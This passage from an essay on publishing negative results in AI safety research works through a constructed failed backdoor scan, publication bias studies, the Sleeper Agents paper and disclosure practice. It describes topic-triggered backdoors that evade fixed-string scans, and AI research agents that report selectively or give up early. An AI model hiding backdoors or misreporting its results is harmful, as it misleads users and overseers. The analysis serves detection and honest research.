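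Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to good practice. Its method missed several targets despite many attempts to improve it, and the agent acknowledged this in its paper. Lee and colleagues criticise it for giving up too early, which is fair in a test of whether agents can reach a goal, but its reporting was honest. If it had kept trying until some version met the targets, and described only that version, it would have been reporting the best of many attempts.

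Some agents seem to favor negative results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions and expected them to exaggerate their findings. Instead, the agents started with more marketable claims and "diligently retired them in favor of negative results". Some of the researchers' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too soon was a kind of cheating. Two papers are too few to show how common this is, but a negative result needs evidence of a serious attempt.

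### A model report

An honest results section for the constructed example can be short. The version below adds one small deviation for illustration and assumes that the team tried only one version of the module. The planned results come first. The main one also belongs in the abstract, along with its target.

> We tested one scan and one detection module on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. The scan flagged 7 of the 20 backdoored models, well short of our 80% target. It also flagged 2 of the 20 clean models, but 20 models are too few to show whether it meets our 5% target for false positives. The module's AUROC was 0.58, below our target of 0.9, and we cannot tell whether the module does better than guessing. All 20 backdoors fired on their known triggers, but we have not yet ruled out a coding error in the scan or the module. We departed from the plan once, when the scan crashed on one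 model with a topic trigger and we reran it with the same settings before looking at any results. The scan would have missed its target whatever the rerun had shown. In an exploratory breakdown, the scan flagged 7 of 8 models with fixed-string triggers and none of 12 with topic triggers. It may work only on fixed strings, and we plan to test this on new models.

| Constructed example | Planned target | Measured | 95% interval | Verdict | Deviation from plan |
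|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | at least 80% | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18% to 57% | refuted | one model rerun after a crash |
| Clean models flagged | at most 5% | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3% to 30% | inconclusive | none |
| AUROC of the detection module | at least 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.76 | refuted | none |
| Exploratory: fixed-string backdoors flagged | none | 7 of 8 (88%) | 53% to 98% | to be tested on new models | unplanned analysis |
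| Exploratory: topic backdoors flagged | none | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0% to 24% | to be tested on new models | unplanned analysis |

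## Why researchers leave failures out, and what conferences have changed

Nobody can count the failed backdoor scans that teams never wrote up, but researchers in other fields have found ways to estimate how much is missing from their literatures, and the gaps can be large.

### How large the skew is

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. They took a random sample of articles and examined the 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

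That count doesn't show that anyone hid a failure, because abstracts would also be positive if the methods worked, and researchers can report failures later in a paper. McGreivy and Hakim therefore also checked whether the methods worked as well as claimed. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine learning solver with that of a standard numerical one. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that their solver outperformed the standard one. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

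Some researchers had compared a fast but rough machine learning solver with a standard solver set to high accuracy. This was unfair, because a standard solver can also run many times faster at lower accuracy. Others had chosen an inefficient standard solver for the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one case, a claimed 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown.

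McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles that claimed to beat standard solvers with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know to be much slower than standard solvers on these problems. Of the 76 abstracts, 61 (80%) compared speed or computation required with standard solvers. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts on physics-informed neural networks (8%) did so, and only 7 of those articles made the comparison anywhere in the text. McGreivy and Hakim take this as a sign that researchers highlight good results and leave out bad ones.

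The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because articles had to compare speed to enter the first group but not the second. Among articles that did compare speed, similar shares reported the comparison in the abstract (5 of 7 in one group and 61 of 76 in the other). Some researchers in the second group may also have left out the speed comparison because the result was already well known. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof. Their case about weak baselines is stronger.

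In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports, which journals accept before any results exist. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Textbooks recommend studies large enough to detect a true effect 80% of the time, so even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of results would normally be positive. A rate of 96% is hard to explain without some selection. But researchers chose which format to use, and many of the registered reports were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original finding. Selective reporting may therefore account for only part of the gap.

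Both of these studies use published work to infer what is missing. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) instead started from a list of experiments that included every study, whatever came of it. The list came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. Among 221 of these studies, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the null results.

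This design can show what happened to the failures, but only for one kind of research. Franco and colleagues thought the bias was probably at least as strong elsewhere in the social sciences, which is a reasonable guess. The design also can't show that a study's result determined whether it was published, because better experiments may both produce clearer results and be easier to publish.

None of these studies covers AI safety, and there may be no comparable count for the field. To make one the way Franco and colleagues did, someone would need a list of the experiments that safety teams had started, including those inside companies.

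### Where failures drop out

Before anyone outside a team can read about its failed scan, somebody has to write a paper, submit it and get it past reviewers. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, a draft follow-up to the study by Franco and colleagues, tried to find out which of these steps loses the most null results. They surveyed researchers who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. The survey covered 107 experiments that TESS had run:

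| What became of the experiment | Main hypothesis significant (61) | Not significant (46) |
|---|---|---|
| No paper written | 8% | 28% |
| Paper written but not submitted | 0% | 15% |
| Submitted but not published | 16% | 11% |
| Published | 75% | 46% |

The gap in publication between significant and null results arises before submission. Journals published 46 of the 56 submitted papers with significant results (82%) and 21 of the 26 without (81%). Moniz and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from researchers' choices, not from editors or reviewers. The version published in 2025, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, again traces the problem to scholars who don't write up null results, but finds that this happens much less often than in the previous decade.

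The 81% figure is weaker evidence about journals than it seems. It comes from 26 submissions, so its 95% interval runs from 62% to 91%. Researchers also chose which null results to submit, and presumably picked those with the best chance of acceptance, such as large studies of questions many people cared about. If so, journals could have held null results to a higher standard and still accepted the same share.

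Jeremy Fox, an ecologist, goes further in Dynamic Ecology's *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026). He describes a 2003 study of Finnish and Swedish PhD theses, in which the former students explained why some of their chapters had never appeared in a journal. Non-significant results were no more common in those chapters than in the published ones. Most of the former students blamed a lack of time or a change of research topic. Fox also cites a recent survey of experimenters in social science, who mostly dropped projects during early data analysis, again for lack of time. Others found their results uninteresting or thought follow-up experiments were needed. He concludes that people shouldn't assume they know how the missing studies differ from the published ones.

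Thesis chapters are an odd place to look for this effect, because PhD students have already written them up, and Franco and colleagues found that most null results are never written up. The reasons people give for dropping a project, such as a lack of time, can also be true but incomplete. In the TESS survey, researchers with null results left their experiments unwritten more than three times as often as those with significant results. This is probably because people make time for papers they expect to publish, rather than because the researchers with null results were that much busier. Likewise, a null result may seem uninteresting to someone because they were hoping for a discovery.

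Fox is right that much of the filtering happens before a reviewer sees anything. A conference's decision to welcome negative results will therefore help only if researchers hear about it and believe it early enough to start writing.

### What a team stands to lose

Researchers leave failures unwritten partly because they expect reviewers to reject them. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). With those odds, a team has good reason to put its effort into its most appealing result. NeurIPS's guidelines list several ways a paper can be significant, including handling a difficult task better than earlier work, which a failed scan can't do. The guidelines also treat a new insight from evaluating existing methods as being as valuable as a new method, but a team may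 doubt that its reviewers will agree.

Reviewers may also not care. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who sent a critical study to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites attempts to reproduce earlier work. He still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted it. More rarely, a reviewer opposes a paper because of a connection to the work it criticizes. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on the subject.

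Even a published failure may do little for a career. One critique that Schaeffer and colleagues mention has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They also describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had outperformed only a badly tuned alternative. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought other researchers wouldn't value a paper about it.

McGreivy and Hakim see a broader version of the problem in scientific machine learning, where academic careers and well-paid industry jobs depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful. Publishing a negative result may weaken the case for the whole field. This applies only partly to AI safety. A specialist in backdoor scans has a similar stake in scans working, but if scans fail, there is more reason to fund safety research.

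Explaining a failure is also hard work. A team can report the detection rate of a working scanner, but if the scanner fails, they may spend weeks inserting triggers at different steps to find out why, and discover only a coding error. Time seems to matter. Moniz and colleagues studied which researchers carried on with a project after TESS rejected their proposal. Their model predicts that 71% would carry on at the 25th percentile of time available for research, and 82% at the 75th. A larger research budget made no detectable difference.

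Some researchers remain attached to their original idea. *Neil Malhotra*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the study by Franco and colleagues, describes two researchers who got null results but eventually published papers supporting their initial hypotheses with different evidence. Their hypotheses may have been right, since the first experiments could have missed a real effect. But readers who didn't know about those experiments would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was. McGreivy and Hakim also attribute some of the bias to good intentions, because people trying to find out how machine learning could help science are less interested in writing about the ways it can't.

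Most researchers support reporting failures in principle. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, a survey of 11,069 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature, 85% said sharing null results is important, though people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond. *Current practices in sharing null results*, which covers the same survey, reports that 53% had worked on at least one project that produced mostly or only null results.

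Employers and funders may also prefer certain results. A company that sells a language model benefits if its safety tools appear to work, and if a trial suggests that the model gives attackers little help. Still, companies do publish some failures. Google DeepMind's team posted its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on a forum, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft listed every backdoor that their scanner missed. But outsiders can't tell how many other failures a company has not published.

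### Overselling safety and overselling danger

In May 2024, Anthropic published a study of sparse autoencoders in one of its large models, and Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, accused the company of overselling its work. Earlier that month, he had made ten predictions about what the study would contain and given each a probability p. A prediction earned 1 − p points if it came true and lost p points if it didn't, so the expected total was zero. By his reckoning, the study scored −0.74. Anthropic had shown that the method could do things relevant to safety, but not that it could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing techniques could.

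Casper praised the experiments but objected that Anthropic had picked examples that showed the method at its best, had not compared it with alternatives, and had then promoted the work as progress in safety. He was starting to suspect "safety washing", research that mainly serves to make a company look responsible. He also thought such promotion had contributed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had made AI models transparent.

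In the discussion, one reader pointed out that the memo came from a16z, a venture capital firm, and that Anthropic's researchers had never claimed to have solved interpretability. One of them, Chris Olah, had just told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper mostly accepted this but thought researchers should still write in a way that makes their claims harder to misuse. Another reader argued that outsiders could run some of the missing comparisons themselves but couldn't test whether the method worked on such a large model.

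Later work supports Casper's complaint about evidence. Ten months after he made it, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, and the probe did better. They used a different task, so their result doesn't show that Anthropic's method would have done worse than a probe, but it does show why the comparison was worth making. Casper's suspicion about motives is much harder to support. A team excited about a new method would also lead with its best examples, and the score of −0.74 measures only how far the study fell short of one person's forecasts.

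Safety researchers can also gain from reporting bad news. The main finding of *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, was that standard safety training failed to remove their backdoors, and it drew wide attention. One critic imagined a team that trained a model to be nice in certain situations, found the niceness hard to remove, and announced that alignment is extremely stable once achieved. The critic expected many safety researchers to protest that nobody could generalise so far from current models, and suspected that some of the same people were celebrating *Sleeper Agents*.

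A member of the *Sleeper Agents* team replied that the paper showed only that deception might be hard to remove, not that it necessarily would be. The team had also reported that safety training worked well on its small models. This is a fair defence of the paper, but a weaker defence of everyone who cited it. Another critic, a longtime backdoor researcher, complained that the AI safety community paid far more attention to such research when it came with a story about dangerous future AI.

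The two sides also disagreed about whether one of the paper's smaller experiments had failed. The team had given its models a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave, and the backdoored models misbehaved much less often than an ordinary model trained only to be helpful. One co-author, who had contributed only to late discussions, called this a negative result by the standard of the original hypothesis and thought the paper had explained it away afterwards. Another team member replied that they hadn't really had a hypothesis and had just been curious. The team could have avoided most of this dispute by writing down a prediction beforehand, or recording that it had none.

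The team in the constructed example could present its failure as alarming news by describing its topic backdoors as a new attack that "evades scanning in 12 of 12 models" and leaving out the target it missed. The number would be correct, but a team promoting an attack benefits from testing it against a poor scanner, so readers would need to know how hard the team had tried to make the scan work.

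### The NeurIPS rules for negative results

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS asked everyone submitting to the main track to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) explains in *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* that it wants to encourage a wider variety of papers. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria according to the contribution type.

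A negative result needs the deeper analysis described earlier, and it must also be significant and original. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, a significant result changes how researchers approach an important question or shows that they should ask it differently. A finding about something few people want doesn't qualify. The paper doesn't have to offer a solution. To count as original, the result must contradict a popular belief. The guidelines' example of an unoriginal result is a proof that a linear classifier can't separate two classes divided by a curved boundary, which is true and important but would surprise nobody.

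NeurIPS names two older papers as models for the new type. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations of why simpler models work on new data can't account for the success of neural networks. Neither paper reports a tool that failed. Both were influential long before the new type existed, so they don't show that NeurIPS will now accept work it would once have rejected.

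There is a good statistical reason to be strict about surprising failures. Suppose a test wrongly fails a working method 20% of the time and correctly fails a useless one 95% of the time. If 80% of the methods in some area work, a failed test is right only about 54% of the time:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.54

If only 20% of the methods work, the same calculation gives 95%. When experts' expectations are roughly accurate, a failure that surprises them is more likely to be a mistake than one they expected, so reviewers should ask for more evidence. But if conferences publish only the surprising failures, readers won't see the ones that are most likely to be real, or know which common expectations anyone has tested.

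NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published acceptance figures by contribution type for 2026. A new category can be harder to get into than an old one. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted only 40 of 496 papers (8%) in its first track for position papers, which argue for a view. It attributed the low rate to the nature of such papers and its strategy for the pilot. When figures for negative results do appear, the number of submissions will matter as much as the acceptance rate in judging whether the policy has worked, because many null results in the TESS studies were never submitted.

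### How the constructed example would fare

On its own, the constructed scan's result of 7 out of 20 shows only that the experiment didn't turn out as hoped. To meet the standard of analysis, the team would have to rule out coding errors and find the step at which the scan lost each trigger it missed.

The team would also need some evidence about whether its 12 topic backdoors respond to any string at all. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 single tokens on each of their models, and the team could run the same test. If no token set off the backdoors, the team could rule out most single-token triggers, but not longer ones.

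The paper would have a better chance of scoring well on significance. Organisations that download models need to know whether they can rely on a clean scan, and a scan that can't detect topic backdoors would leave them exposed. But the team has tested only one scan on one small collection of models. To support a claim about fixed-trigger scans in general, they would need to test several scanners on more kinds of model.

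The biggest obstacle is likely to be showing that the result is surprising. A reviewer could object that nobody expected a search for strings to find a trigger that is a topic, and that Bullwinkel and colleagues had already limited their claims mainly to fixed triggers. The team could point to evidence that some backdoors respond to strings they weren't trained on, including the names of other politicians in the study by Hughes and colleagues. This would show that the question was open, but not that most researchers expected the search to work. A detection module that found no sign of any backdoor might be more surprising, since other researchers have reported features shared by different backdoors. But with an AUROC interval of 0.40 to 0.76, the team can't claim that its module found nothing.

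A paper on a failed backdoor scan might not belong under "Negative Results". NeurIPS discusses a paper that reports negative findings about AI in healthcare and places it in the separate Evaluations & Datasets Track because the paper focuses mainly on experimental evaluation. The same reasoning could apply to a test of two tools on 40 models. Researchers can't change a paper's type after submission or send the same paper to two tracks, so the team would have to choose correctly before submitting.

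The paper would probably fail the main-track criteria as it stands, mostly because the analysis is unfinished and the result isn't surprising enough, but neither problem makes the 7 out of 20 figure less accurate.

### Other places to publish a failure

Since 2020, a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has collected papers about sensible ideas that failed in practice, and its organisers have asked for an attempt to explain why. A team whose backdoor scan failed could submit a paper with only a partial diagnosis, since workshops generally accept work in progress. However, fewer people are likely to read a workshop paper than a conference paper, and it usually counts for less when its authors apply for jobs.

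TMLR's criteria are the least demanding in that a paper doesn't have to be surprising or report an improvement. Reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The team could meet the first condition by claiming only that this scan missed most of the backdoors in this collection. The paper might still fail the second if reviewers respond with the indifference that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. TMLR papers can also reach a conference audience. NeurIPS (2026) invited 64 of them for presentation at its 2026 meeting.

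Schaeffer and colleagues want major conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, mainly for papers that challenge influential published work. They argue that conferences, unlike journals, rarely have a formal way to correct a paper they have accepted. For example, the Doc2Vec method has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two creators has said publicly that he couldn't reproduce the other's results. Readers could learn this only by piecing together scattered online comments.

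Reviewers for the proposed track would assess whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original work, and how influential that work was. The original researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the proposal to the track NeurIPS created for datasets and benchmarks after deciding that ordinary reviewing gave people too little reason to work on them.

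Some researchers might use a conference track for refutations to pursue grudges or complain about trivial mistakes. A refutation can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a team that claimed to have broken a defence against adversarial attacks, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. They think strict criteria and a reply from the original researchers would limit both problems, and they suggest starting with a pilot. That seems plausible, but nobody will know until a conference tries it.

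| Venue | What it wants from a negative result | Fit with the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, "Negative Results" type | deeper analysis, an important question and a surprise | poor, mainly for lack of analysis and surprise |
| "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop | a sensible idea that failed, with some explanation | good, after a partial diagnosis |
| TMLR | supported claims that interest some readers | good, if the claims are narrow |
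| Proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track | a rigorous challenge to influential work | poor, since the result refutes no published claim |

The proposed track would therefore help someone who showed that a famous scanner doesn't do what its creators claimed. It would do less for a team whose own idea didn't work, although Schaeffer and colleagues would let researchers criticise their own published papers.

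All these venues depend on a researcher deciding to write, and other proposals try to influence that decision. McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning conferences to offer registered reports. Malhotra, one of the researchers behind the TESS study, suggests in the Stanford Graduate School of Business article that databases could track null results and that researchers who fail to register theirs could face sanctions. Moniz and colleagues raise the possibility that funders could require a write-up. This could reach studies that are never submitted to a conference, and a funder already knows which experiments it paid for, but it would do little about experiments that companies fund themselves.

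## Whether a team should publish a failed scan

There are three arguments for publishing a failed scan: it saves other teams from repeating the work, it corrects the evidence people use to judge scanners, and a team that announced a test, or took money for it, owes people the outcome. Each argument depends on assumptions that hold for some failed scans but not others.

### Saving others the same work

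*Position*, the 2024 paper on negative results in machine learning, argues that the field is so large that people working on similar problems keep having the same ideas. For example, two groups independently developed the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG at about the same time. When both groups succeed, the worst outcome is two similar papers, but if an idea fails and nobody publishes the result, one group after another can use time and computing power rediscovering that it fails.

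For this to be a reason to publish a failed scan, four things have to be true:

1. Other teams are likely to try something similar.
2. They will find the record before they start.
3. The record will change what they do.
4. The work it saves is worth more than the time spent writing it.

The first is plausible for backdoor scans, since anyone can download models and plant backdoors in them. The third doesn't require other teams to give up. *Position* points out that a team that still believes in the idea can use the failure to choose a better starting point, such as testing topic triggers first. *Position* also gives cases where a published failure led to progress. For example, a 1994 analysis of why recurrent neural networks were hard to train led to a design that largely avoided the problem. But that was a failure of an established method, and *Position* concedes that such failures are already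 received better than failures of a new idea.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the team writes. Suppose a short report takes one week, a full paper takes eight, and repeating the scan would take another team ten. The short report saves time on average if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing one repeat. The paper would need more than an 80% chance, unless it also taught people something else.

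Lee thinks the second premise used to fail. When finding a relevant failure took more effort than trying again, it made sense to leave failures unpublished. Language models can now search and compare records across many laboratories and languages, which Lee argues has made retrieval far easier. Lee offers no experimental support for this argument. The paper proposes two experiments, but they would test whether language models overestimate the chance that clinical trials will succeed, and whether records of failed trials improve their forecasts. Neither would show whether researchers with access to such records repeat fewer failures.

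### Correcting the evidence on scanners

People choose scanners partly based on published results, which look too good when failures go unpublished. Publishing failures would correct this if readers saw them and took them into account.

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how much unpublished failures affect readers' belief in a claim. In the model, researchers keep testing one claim, and readers update their belief in it after each published result. Every success is published but only some failures are, and readers don't allow for the unpublished ones.

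Suppose teams are testing the claim that a certain kind of scanner works. Each test has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it's true and a 5% chance if it's false. A published success therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a published failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the claim is false and 100 teams test it, about five will succeed by luck. If those five publish, along with only five of the 95 teams that failed, readers who started at even odds will put the odds that the scanner works at more than 400 to 1.

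The model also implies a minimum share of failures that must appear in print. Below it, each new publication on average strengthens belief in a false claim. If α is the chance that a test supports a false claim and β the chance that it fails to support a true one, the minimum is

α ln((1 − β)/α) / [(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β)]

With the figures above, the minimum is about 9%. If selective reporting raises the real chance of a false success to 25% while readers still assume 5%, the minimum is about 59%.

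Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. They published only three of the 24 negative trials as negative, and they reframed five more of the negative trials and published them as positive. A reader of the published trials would have counted 42 positive trials out of 45, although only 38 of the 62 registered trials were positive.

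The model applies best to claims that attract one or two dozen studies. Few backdoor scanners have had that many independent tests, so a single published failure could change readers' opinions a good deal. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues found that their Harry Potter backdoor hardly leaked, which gave readers some reason to doubt that a scanner tested on fixed strings would also work on topics.

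Publishing a failed scan can help people judge that scanner, but it may do less to make other teams more careful. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* describes a model in which laboratories compete for funding and careless methods produce more false positives. In that model, publishing negative results generally reduced false discoveries only if those results brought nearly as much prestige as positive ones.

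### What a clean scan shows

The constructed example shows what a user stands to lose if the team hides its result. Suppose 5% of the models in a repository have backdoors. If p is that share, s the scan's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the chance that a model has a backdoor after the scan finds nothing is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For 10,000 models, 500 of them backdoored, the hoped-for and measured figures give:

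| Constructed example | Hoped for | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Backdoored models that pass the scan | 100 of 500 | 325 of 500 |
| Clean models that pass the scan | 9,025 of 9,500 | 8,550 of 9,500 |
| Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor | 1.1% | 3.7% |

The scan the team hoped for would cut the risk by nearly four-fifths, but the one it has cuts it by only about a quarter. An organisation willing to accept a 2% risk would use a model that passed the hoped-for scan, but it should want further checks on a model that passed the existing one.

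The scan falls short even allowing for uncertainty in the measured figures. At the most favourable ends of both 95% intervals, the remaining risk is 2.3%, about twice what the team had hoped for. At the least favourable ends, it is 5.8%, higher than before the scan.

The type of trigger matters even more. If all the backdoors in the repository used fixed strings, and the scan caught seven in eight of them as it did in the example, the risk after a clean scan would be about 0.7%. If they all used topics and the scan caught none, the risk would rise from 5% to about 5.5%, because the scan would remove some clean models and no backdoored ones. A user who had read only that the scan detects 88% of fixed-string backdoors might assume the risk was 0.7% when it was closer to 5.5%.

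Hiding a scan's failure leaves users more confident than the evidence allows if they have some reason to expect the scan to work, for example because they read the team's announcement or saw good results for similar scanners. If nobody outside the team has heard of the scan, hiding the failure misleads no one, but it still leaves a gap in the evidence.

*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues that policymakers and the public also need negative results to know what AI can currently do. For instance, a government considering whether to require backdoor scans would want to know how often they miss backdoors.

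### Keeping a promise to report

The third argument for publishing applies however useful the result is. A team that announces a test or accepts a grant for it gives people reason to expect an answer. Another team may then put off a similar test, or a repository's maintainers may plan to adopt the scan. If they hear nothing, they can't tell whether the scan failed or is merely late. Since the team created the expectation, it should report the outcome, even if the scan failed.

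On this argument, a team owes an answer only to people who had reason to expect one. A private funder may be satisfied with a private report. A company that tries an idea with its own money and tells nobody has not promised anyone an answer, although the other two arguments may still apply to it. The case for a public answer is much stronger if the team used public money or announced the work publicly.

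In the summary of their final report on TrojAI, a programme funded by the US government, Reese and colleagues write that defenders who try to remove a backdoor can't be certain the model is completely clean. They also call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models.

The report also covers smaller negative results. In one experiment, researchers looked for signs that a sparse autoencoder had learned a feature for a backdoor with the trigger word "playfully". If it had, text containing the word should have shared fewer features with other text in the backdoored model than in a clean one. This happened in several layers, but the overlap also fell between harmless inputs. The researchers concluded that they couldn't say the autoencoder had learned such a feature, but added that this didn't mean autoencoders can't learn one. The experiment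 would have made a thin paper, but it takes up only a few paragraphs of a report of more than 350 pages. Few people will come across it by browsing, so Lee's point about easier searching matters here.

### The risk of a flood

Most ideas fail, often for dull reasons. If every team wrote up every failure, readers would have to sort through thousands of reports of bugs, tiny samples and ideas that nobody else would have tried. Reviewers are already overloaded. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and AI agents that run experiments and write papers could add many more. Lee wants failures published, but warns that a large number of low-effort reports might be worse than the current lack of reports.

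There is also a statistical argument for not publishing every result. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated researchers who repeatedly measured the same effect. The researchers either published every study or published only those whose results differed significantly from the average of those already published. Forty papers under the selective policy gave as accurate an estimate as 68 papers under the policy of publishing everything.

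However, the researchers had to run 704 studies, on average, to produce those 40 papers. If they had published all 704, the typical error of the estimate would have been less than a third as large. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) objected in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing* that the comparison ignored the time and money spent on the unpublished studies. When they simulated an effect that was really zero, researchers who published everything needed about four studies to show that the effect was too small to matter, while those who published selectively needed about 114.

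De Winter and Happee do not recommend selective publication in practice either. Their result holds only if researchers keep testing the current consensus. When the simulated researchers instead published any result that differed significantly from zero, their estimate settled about a third too high.

The flood objection is therefore mainly a reason not to turn every failure into a paper, and it doesn't justify discarding the results. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) proposes judging a negative result by whether the question is important, the experiments are rigorous, the conclusion is reproducible and the researchers have examined other plausible explanations. Failures that don't meet these criteria can go into a searchable database or an appendix, where they take up little of readers' time. *Position* suggests that conferences encourage short sections on failed attempts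 in papers about methods that worked. It advises against scoring papers higher for including them, because researchers might then invent failures.

### The risk of discrediting a sound method

A team with a bug in its code could report that a good scanner doesn't work. Users might then abandon it, and funders might lose interest. People often discover that a reported success was mistaken when they try to use the method, but a mistaken report of failure may discourage anyone from trying. Experts can disagree about whether even a careful experiment was a fair test, as they did about Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders.

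*Position* replies that successes can be just as unreliable, since a method may do well only because of lucky settings. That's true, but one genuine success shows that a method can work, while one genuine failure shows only that it didn't work the way this team used it.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes how researchers nearly made this kind of mistake. They were testing a detector for faked images that included extra components for analysing frequencies. The detector seemed to do worse than the alternative at first, but the gap disappeared when they changed how they trained it. With matched training, the extra components still brought no detectable benefit. If the researchers had published the first comparison, they would have reported a weakness in the detector that actually came from its training.

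In the model by Nissen and colleagues, readers nearly always end up accepting true claims, even when every negative result is published, because a sound method succeeds in most tests and, with the error rates above, one success outweighs one mistaken failure. But this works only if someone runs the later tests. Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that one or two unlucky early results can lead readers to reject a true claim they already doubted, and that researchers sometimes lose interest. Both could easily happen to a little-known backdoor scanner.

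The objection is therefore a strong reason for the team to limit its claims and publish its code, settings and positive controls, so that others can find any mistake. It's a weaker reason to withhold the result, because doing so protects bad scanners as well as good ones. In the model report for the constructed example, the team already admits that it hasn't ruled out a coding error.

### The time it takes

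Safety teams are often small, and a researcher who spends a month explaining an old failure can't spend it building a better scanner. If backdoored models are an urgent threat, the delay could do more harm than the paper does good. The team also bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it. Lee doesn't solve this problem, or those of intellectual property and competition between laboratories.

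Much of the work, such as tracing each miss to its cause, adding scanners and answering reviewers, is needed only for a full paper. A short record takes far less time, particularly if the team can take the hypotheses, targets and methods from a plan it wrote in advance. The model report for the constructed example is under 200 words. Nissen and colleagues suggest that posting a negative result as a preprint, without peer review, may make it visible enough.

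A team with a promising new scanner to build can reasonably post a short record of the failed scan and move on. But if the new scanner resembles the old one, the team will need to know why the old one failed, whether or not it publishes a full account.

### Helping attackers

Publishing that the scan missed all 12 topic backdoors could help attackers, who could immediately start using topics as triggers. Defenders may not be able to respond as quickly. A software company can often fix a flaw once it knows about it, but nobody may know how to make this scan detect topics.

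How much an attacker gains from a published failure depends on what they could have found out alone. If the scan is public, an attacker can plant a few backdoors and see which ones it misses, as the team did. People who only download models are much less likely to run such tests, so secrecy would mostly hide the weakness from them. If a repository runs the scan privately, attackers can't test it as easily, and the objection to publishing is stronger.

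Publishing a failed scan can also help defenders, who can stop relying on the scan alone, and researchers, who can look for ways to improve it. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 generated texts with their own method, the only text related to the backdoor ranked second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic, so the result only hints that the two approaches might work well together, but the team found it by examining a weakness.

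Security researchers have a standard way to handle this conflict, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes. Under the same approach, a team with a failed scan has three alternatives to withholding the result entirely.

Before publishing, the team can privately tell the scanner's developers and any repository that relies on it. Finding the right people may be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure, but many researchers didn't know that such systems existed. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies usually has to report it to each one separately, so Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations.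 It accepts hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to an incident, as well as flaws in particular products. A scan that passes backdoored models could arguably count as a hazard, even if the only backdoors it is known to have missed are ones the team planted.

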